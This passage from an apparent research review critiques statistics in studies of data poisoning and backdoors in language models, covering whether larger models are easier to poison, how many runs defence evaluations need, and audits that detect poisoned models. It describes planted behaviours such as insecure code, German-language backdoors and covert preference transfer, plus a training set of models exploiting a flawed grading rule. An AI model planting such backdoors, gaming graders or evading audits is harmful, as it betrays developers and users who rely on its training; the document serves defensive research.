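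When Bowen and colleagues left Gemma-2 out, the size trend became significant for all three kinds of poison at almost every epoch. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because dropping the lowest of eight estimated slopes would raise the average by about 0.6 of its original standard error even if all eight families had the same true slope and differed only by chance. It would also make the remaining families look more consistent. The researchers corrected for selection when they estimated Gemma-2's own slope, but they describe no such correction for the analysis without it.

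### When the score rises with ability

The scores reflect the quality of a model's answers as well as how often an attack succeeds. In the code attack, an answer's score is positive if it contains the security flaw and negative if it doesn't, and the size of the score depends on how far the answer's quality is above the middle of a five-point scale. Consider two models that always write safe code before fine-tuning and always write insecure code afterwards. If one writes code of quality 5, its score moves from −1 to 1, and this change gives it a learned score of 2. If the other writes code of quality 4, its score moves from −0.5 to 0.5, a learned score of 1. The model that writes better code appears twice as vulnerable, although the attack worked equally well on both. Larger models usually write better code, so this effect alone could make them appear easier to poison. The commentary score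 has a similar problem because it rewards specific and persuasive answers. Reporting the share of responses with the planted behaviour would remove this effect.

The harmful-answer results need a different control. The poisoned examples were mixed into harmless passages from books, and fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. To separate the effect of the poison from the effect of the books, the researchers would have to subtract the score of the same model fine-tuned on the books alone, rather than its score before fine-tuning. Bowen and colleagues suggest that safety training may be easier to remove from larger models, which would make them appear easier to poison.

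### Saturation and training settings

A size trend can disappear when success rates are close to 0% or 100%, because even a large shift in log-odds hardly changes the rates there. In the sentiment attack by Wan and colleagues, success levelled off between 3 and 11 billion parameters because the 3-billion model was already near 100%. A test with fewer poisoned examples might have shown a difference between the two models, in either direction.

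Saturation could also explain an odd result in Bowen and colleagues' data. For the Biden commentary, the size trend was stronger at higher poison shares after one epoch, but at lower shares after three. Perhaps only models trained on higher shares had learned enough after one epoch for size to matter. By the third, those models may have been near the maximum, leaving differences only at lower shares. The paper treats this analysis as exploratory, which is a reason not to conclude from it that size matters more, or less, at very low poison shares.

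Training settings can affect poisoning success as much as model size is thought to. Wan and colleagues reduced poisoning success on the 3-billion-parameter model from 92.8% to 29.9% by cutting the learning rate to a tenth, and to 21.4% by stopping after two epochs instead of ten. If small models need a higher learning rate or more epochs to learn the same amount, a comparison at identical settings will make them look resistant when they are only undertrained. Bowen and colleagues also used one learning rate for all their models.

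PoisonForge shows that a training choice can change how models of similar size rank in vulnerability to poisoning. Sun and colleagues normally trained models to predict only the responses. Under that method, Gemma-2-9B was the least vulnerable of three models, at 33.5%, compared with 37.1% for Qwen-2-7B and 45.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. When they trained the models to predict the instructions as well, Gemma became the most vulnerable, at 26.3%, while Llama fell to 22.5% and Qwen to 4.4%. A study that compared one large Gemma with one small Qwen could therefore find a size trend under one method and no trend, or the opposite trend, under the other.

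### Size in pretraining

*Winter Soldier* (2025) planted secret responses in models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters by poisoning their pretraining data. The paper concludes that larger models are more sensitive to poisoning, citing p-values as low as 10^−55 for the largest. But these p-values come from tests of whether a trained model has learned the secret responses, not of whether models of different sizes learn them differently. The poison may also have been more effective for some sizes than others. On the same 135-million-parameter model, poison crafted with a model of that size gave a p-value of 8 × 10^−4, while poison crafted with the 1.4-billion-parameter model gave 3 × 10^−11. If each model received poison crafted with a model of its own size, the largest model also received the most effective poison.

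Souly and colleagues mostly increased model size and the amount of clean data together, but two of their configurations differed in size while using similar amounts of data. The 600-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens and the 2-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion both required between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. Size therefore made no large difference here, but the required number could still have differed by a factor of up to 2.5.

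### A trend in some families and a test for a general law

Current evidence supports the claim that larger models in several families learn openly demonstrated behaviour more readily from the same fine-tuning data at the same settings. This trend is partly uncertain because of the scoring and the shared learning rate, and Gemma-2 is a likely exception. The evidence does not show that larger models are easier to poison in general. PoisonForge's conclusion that size does not matter is no better established, because 12 models are too few to rule out a substantial effect.

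A decisive study would compare the amount of poison that each model needs, not success at one poison count. For each size in each family, researchers would train several models at each of several poison counts and fit a dose-response curve. If k₅₀ is the count at which a typical run reaches 50% success, then within one family

ln k₅₀ = a − λ ln N,

where a is a constant for the family. A positive λ means that larger models need less poison. With λ = 0.2, for example, each doubling of size would lower the required count by 13%. Because k₅₀ lies in the middle of the curve, saturation would not distort it.

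Researchers should use the same clean data for every model size. They should choose the learning rate and training length separately for each model, based on its performance on clean data, and then repeat part of the study with shared settings to see whether the trend depends on choosing them separately. Each model also needs an unpoisoned control and a score that does not rise just because a model is more capable.

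Six families would be a sensible minimum. If size made no difference, six independent estimates of λ would all have the same sign about 3% of the time, compared with about 6% for five. With models of 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters in each family, and a standard error of 15% on each k₅₀, the standard error of λ for one family would be about 0.08. Testing each model at five poison counts, with five runs per count, would take 450 runs across the six families. At PoisonForge's typical half an hour per run, that is 225 GPU hours, though this design's larger share of 32-billion-parameter models would increase that total.

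## Whether reported defence gains hold up across repeated runs

The effect of a defence is the attack success rate without it minus the rate with it. Both rates vary between training runs, so the difference varies more than either. If each rate has a standard deviation of σ, and researchers train R models with the defence and R without, the standard error of the effect is σ√(2/R). In the least stable PoisonForge configuration, σ was about 16 points. At that σ, if researchers trained one model with the defence and one without, a useless defence would appear to lower success by 20 points or more in 19% of experiments.

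### Comparing defended and undefended runs

Filtering the training data can change a model's behaviour by chance, even when the filter removes nothing harmful. Deleting one example moves every later example up a place and changes the batches, so retraining produces a different model even with the same seed. Researchers can control for this by deleting the same number of examples at random and retraining. Defences that start from a finished poisoned model, such as further safety training, are easier to test because researchers can measure the same model before and after.

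A defence can also look effective when the attack would have failed without it. Suppose a backdoor forms in 70% of runs, and the attack succeeds 95% of the time when it forms and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If a study trained only defended models, the attack would fail in 30% of them even if the defence did nothing.

Leaving out undefended runs in which the attack failed creates another bias if the defence involves retraining. The remaining undefended runs would all have 95% attack success, while new runs with a useless filter would average 68%, so the filter would appear to lower attack success by 27 points. To avoid this, researchers can choose a configuration in which the attack nearly always works, then count every run in both groups. If the defence starts from an already poisoned model, they can safely restrict the test to models in which the backdoor clearly formed.

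Researchers can estimate a defence's effect with less noise by matching runs in pairs, one with the defence and one without. Both runs in a pair use the same poisoned examples, initial weights and test prompts, and as far as possible the same training order. With R pairs, a variance of σ² for each run's result and a correlation of ρ within pairs, matching reduces the variance of the estimated effect from 2σ²/R to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/R. Matching helps only if the shared choices cause much of the variation, and researchers need several pairs to find out whether they do.

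### How many runs a comparison needs

To detect a true drop of Δ points with 80% probability, using a test at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

R = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/Δ²

runs. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% probability. For a 20-point drop with σ = 16, the formula gives 10 runs per group, or 11 after allowing for the fact that researchers must estimate σ from the same runs. A 10-point drop would take about 41. With matched pairs and a correlation of 0.5, the 20-point drop would need about eight pairs, or 16 runs in total instead of 22.

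Large effects take far fewer runs to detect than small ones. If a defence lowers attack success from 93% to 20%, a study with three runs per group would detect the drop 98% of the time. But a study of that size would reliably detect only drops of about 49 percentage points or more, so it could easily miss a useful defence.

### Filtering, early stopping and a lower learning rate

Wan and colleagues tried three defences against their sentiment attack on the 3-billion-parameter model, using 100 poisoned examples with wrong labels. They mention no repeated runs for any of the defences.

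| Defence | Sentences misclassified | Reported loss of validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | – |
| Delete the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss and retrain | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Stop after two epochs instead of ten | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Cut the learning rate to a tenth | 29.9% | 8.0% |

The filter works because poisoned examples with wrong labels tend to have a high loss, or prediction error, until the model learns them. The researchers trained a model for two epochs, ranked the training examples by loss and deleted the top 6.3%. This removed half of the 100 poisoned examples, whereas deleting the same number of examples at random would have removed about six.

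Misclassification fell by 57.6 points. With one run with the filter and one without, a drop that large is statistically significant if the standard deviation across runs is below about 21 points, so the filter probably helped. However, about 50 poisoned examples remained, and an attack with 50 examples might have been weaker anyway. Training a model on 50 poisoned examples chosen at random would show whether it matters which ones the filter removes.

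The result also depends heavily on when the researchers measured the loss. To remove half of the poison, they would have had to delete 22.4% of the data if they had measured it before fine-tuning, and 53.2% if they had measured it after six epochs. Random deletion removes half of the poison at 50%, so after six epochs the filter was slightly worse than chance. The researchers could tell that two epochs worked well because they knew which examples were poisoned, but a developer would not know which ones were.

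The best time to measure probably varies between runs too. Wan and colleagues saw the biggest changes in poisoning success after three to six epochs, and a run that learned the poison sooner would shorten the period in which the filter works. A full replicate of this defence therefore needs a new scoring model as well as a new final model.

Researchers can evaluate early stopping in a single run by testing the model after two epochs and again after ten. The 71.4-point difference is too large for ordinary noise to explain, but it comes from one attack at one poison count, and a stronger attack might succeed within two epochs.

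The ranking of the three defences is much less certain than their benefit. Early stopping beat the lower learning rate by 8.5 points and the filter by 13.8. Even if σ were only 7 points, chance could produce gaps of that size between single runs. The accuracy losses might also change with another seed.

### Training the backdoor away

Souly and colleagues tested whether later training could remove a backdoor that made models answer in German. Their "simulated alignment" data paired German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They poisoned two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, one with 90 examples and the other with 180, each in a dataset of 10,000. After training on at least 100 alignment examples, attack success was below 30% but not zero.

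They also trained a poisoned Pythia-6.9B on 2,000 alignment examples. Attack success fell to nearly zero, whether or not they had first given the model general instruction tuning on 52,000 examples.

These comparisons are matched, since each defended model began as a poisoned one. But the appendix describes no repeated runs, and the three models differ in poison count or architecture. Even if all three count as successes of one defence, its failure rate could still be as high as 63%. Even a result of zero in 100 responses would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%.

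More runs would not settle how useful the defence is in practice. The alignment data targeted the planted behaviour directly, which would require the developer to know already to discourage answers in German. Since ordinary clean training can also gradually remove a backdoor, the GPT-3.5-Turbo test needs a control trained on the same number of English questions. Souly and colleagues say that their work does not assess whether backdoors survive realistic safety training.

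### When researchers report that defences fail

A claim that a defence does not work also needs enough runs, because noise can hide a real benefit. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that their attack survived all 11 data defences they tested. They told a "teacher" model to love a target (a particular person, country or religion) and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They then deleted any answers that seemed to refer to the target. Other models trained on the remaining answers still tended to name the target as their favourite.

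They measured success with about 50 "name your favourite" questions. One score counts only the target, and a broader score also accepts related answers, such as Christianity for Catholicism. As a control, they deleted 10% of the examples at random. The table shows averages over four targets and two trained models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini. The intervals are t-intervals calculated from the eight differences between each defence and the control.

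| Defence | Target named (%) | Target or related answer named (%) | Fall in target named, compared with control (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 58.3 | 69.3 | – |
| Word-frequency filter | 59.4 | 66.3 | −1.1 (−9.7 to 7.5) |
| Word-frequency filter with matching clean data | 60.4 | 72.3 | −2.1 (−9.2 to 5.0) |
| Model judge | 56.8 | 71.5 | 1.5 (−6.6 to 9.6) |
| Model judge told about the attack | 51.1 | 63.0 | 7.1 (−0.2 to 14.5) |
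| Paraphrasing every answer | 35.8 | 45.8 | 22.5 (4.9 to 40.1) |

The four filters had little chance of working because every training example was poisoned. No filter removed more than 6% of the examples, so the models still trained only on poisoned data. The intervals rule out large benefits for these filters but not a 5-point drop.

Paraphrasing did better than the paper's phrase "marginal reductions" suggests. It gave the lowest score for the target itself in seven of the eight comparisons, but the highest in the eighth, GPT-4.1 Mini with the United Kingdom. On the broader score, it did better than the control in all eight. The two models shared the same four datasets, so the comparisons include only four independent sets of poison. Averaging the two models for each target widens the interval for the fall in the target's own score to between −7 and 52 points. The broader score falls by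 23.5 points, with an interval of 5 to 42. Paraphrasing therefore probably weakens this attack without stopping it.

Individual entries are much noisier than the averages. The broader score accepts every answer that counts as naming the target, so it could never be lower than the naming score if both were calculated from the same responses. Yet it is lower in ten of the 48 entries, by 16 points in one case. The researchers must have used different responses for the two scores, and the gaps roughly show how much a score from 50 responses can vary between samples.

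Draganov and colleagues say that computing costs limited them to testing significance on results pooled across runs. They pooled 32 undefended runs, which matches one run for each combination of four targets, four trained models and two teachers. The spread among those runs reflects both chance and consistent differences between targets and models, so it cannot show how much the result for any one combination would vary across repeated runs.

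For one defence, the researchers trained a classifier on actual poisoned examples and discarded everything it did not label clean. After training on the remaining data, GPT-4.1 Mini named Stalin in none of about 50 responses, which means that model's true rate is at most about 6%. A failed attack is unlikely to explain this, because nine other versions of GPT-4.1 Mini, trained on the Stalin data after random deletion or some form of filtering, named him in 47% to 76% of responses.

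But the same classifier left attack success at 34% to 56% for the other three targets, so the 0% result may not carry over to another attack. The classifier picked the right class only about 30% of the time, from five classes of which four were poisoned, and it may have discarded a large part of the data. If it did, randomly deleting 10% of the data is too small a control.

### What remains after filtering

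A filter's effect can depend on the mix of poisoned and clean examples it leaves behind. In a smaller experiment, Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 poisoned with 6,000 clean. They conclude that this attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples, which would make dilution with clean data a possible defence.

With Clarke and colleagues' number lists, diluting the poison strengthened the attack. A filter that removed half of the poison from a mostly poisoned dataset could therefore make such an attack stronger.

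Clarke and colleagues found a similar problem with inoculation prompting. In this defence, developers give the harmful training examples an instruction that requests the bad behaviour, to make the model less likely to show it when the instruction is absent. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples, with three runs per setting. When every example showed a model exploiting a flawed grading rule under such an instruction, 6.7% of the trained model's answers to general questions under that instruction were misaligned, about the same as before training. When only 20% of the examples were of this kind and the rest were ordinary answers, the figure rose to 15.7%.

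The defence still worked under a normal assistant prompt, where the rate hardly changed. But an evaluation using only the harmful examples would have missed the increase, no matter how many seeds it included.

No published defence evaluation for preference data appears to repeat training under several seeds. Doing so would be expensive for reinforcement learning from human feedback, because each run would need a new reward model as well as a new chat model.

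### Detecting poisoned models

An audit tries to identify a poisoned model after training. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, audited 108 versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, poisoned with attacks based on PoisonForge. Their method compares each model with the original on 141 tasks and shortlists the three where the two models' next-token probabilities differ most. It then samples 90 responses per shortlisted task and flags the model if a string the original never produced appears in at least 60% of them.

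The audit identified the correct target task for 56 of the 108 models. When the researchers resampled the responses with two other seeds, the totals were 55 and 53. These repeats used the same trained models, prompts and shortlists, so they measure only the randomness of the responses. Individual verdicts can also change while the totals stay similar. If a planted word appears in 65% of a model's responses on average, an audit with 90 independent responses would miss it about one time in seven.

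The false alarms show why the trained model is the right unit to count. The audit flagged the same one of 30 clean models under all three sampling seeds. Counting this as three false alarms in 90 audits would give a 95% interval of about 1% to 9% for the false-alarm rate. Counting models gives one false alarm in 30, and the interval extends to 17%.

Sun and colleagues retrained 18 of the 108 configurations with a second training seed, all of which used names as the planted content. When given the target task, the detection step flagged 45 of 47 successful attacks across two training seeds and two sampling seeds. This is encouraging, but some models appear twice among the 47, and the other 90 configurations have only one training run each.

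Only 53 of the 108 attacks reached 60% success, and the audit identified the correct task for 45 of those. Reporting successful attacks separately is sensible, because a poisoned model that the audit misses does little harm if it rarely shows the planted behaviour. However, the researchers used the same 90 responses and the same 60% threshold to decide both whether an attack had succeeded and whether the detection step would flag it. This made detection automatic for 35 of the 38 successful attacks that planted a fixed word or sentence, once the audit tested the right task. Measuring attack success on a separate set of responses would remove this overlap.

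The paper handles failed attacks well in its test of an attacker who varies the planted words to avoid detection. Ten of the 12 attacks had success rates below 60%, and the audit caught the other two. The researchers don't claim that the audit resists such attackers, and catching two out of two is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 22%.

Changes to the prompts and training data mattered far more than the sampling seed. When the researchers reworded the task instructions, correct reports fell from 55 to 34, partly because the attacks became weaker. They also retrained 12 of the poisoned models with more kinds of clean data. With 20 clean tasks, a shortlist of three gave eight correct reports and a shortlist of ten gave six. With 100 clean tasks, the shortlist of three gave one and the shortlist of ten gave eight. The gap between one and eight is hard to attribute to chance, but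 the gap between eight and six could easily disappear with another training seed.
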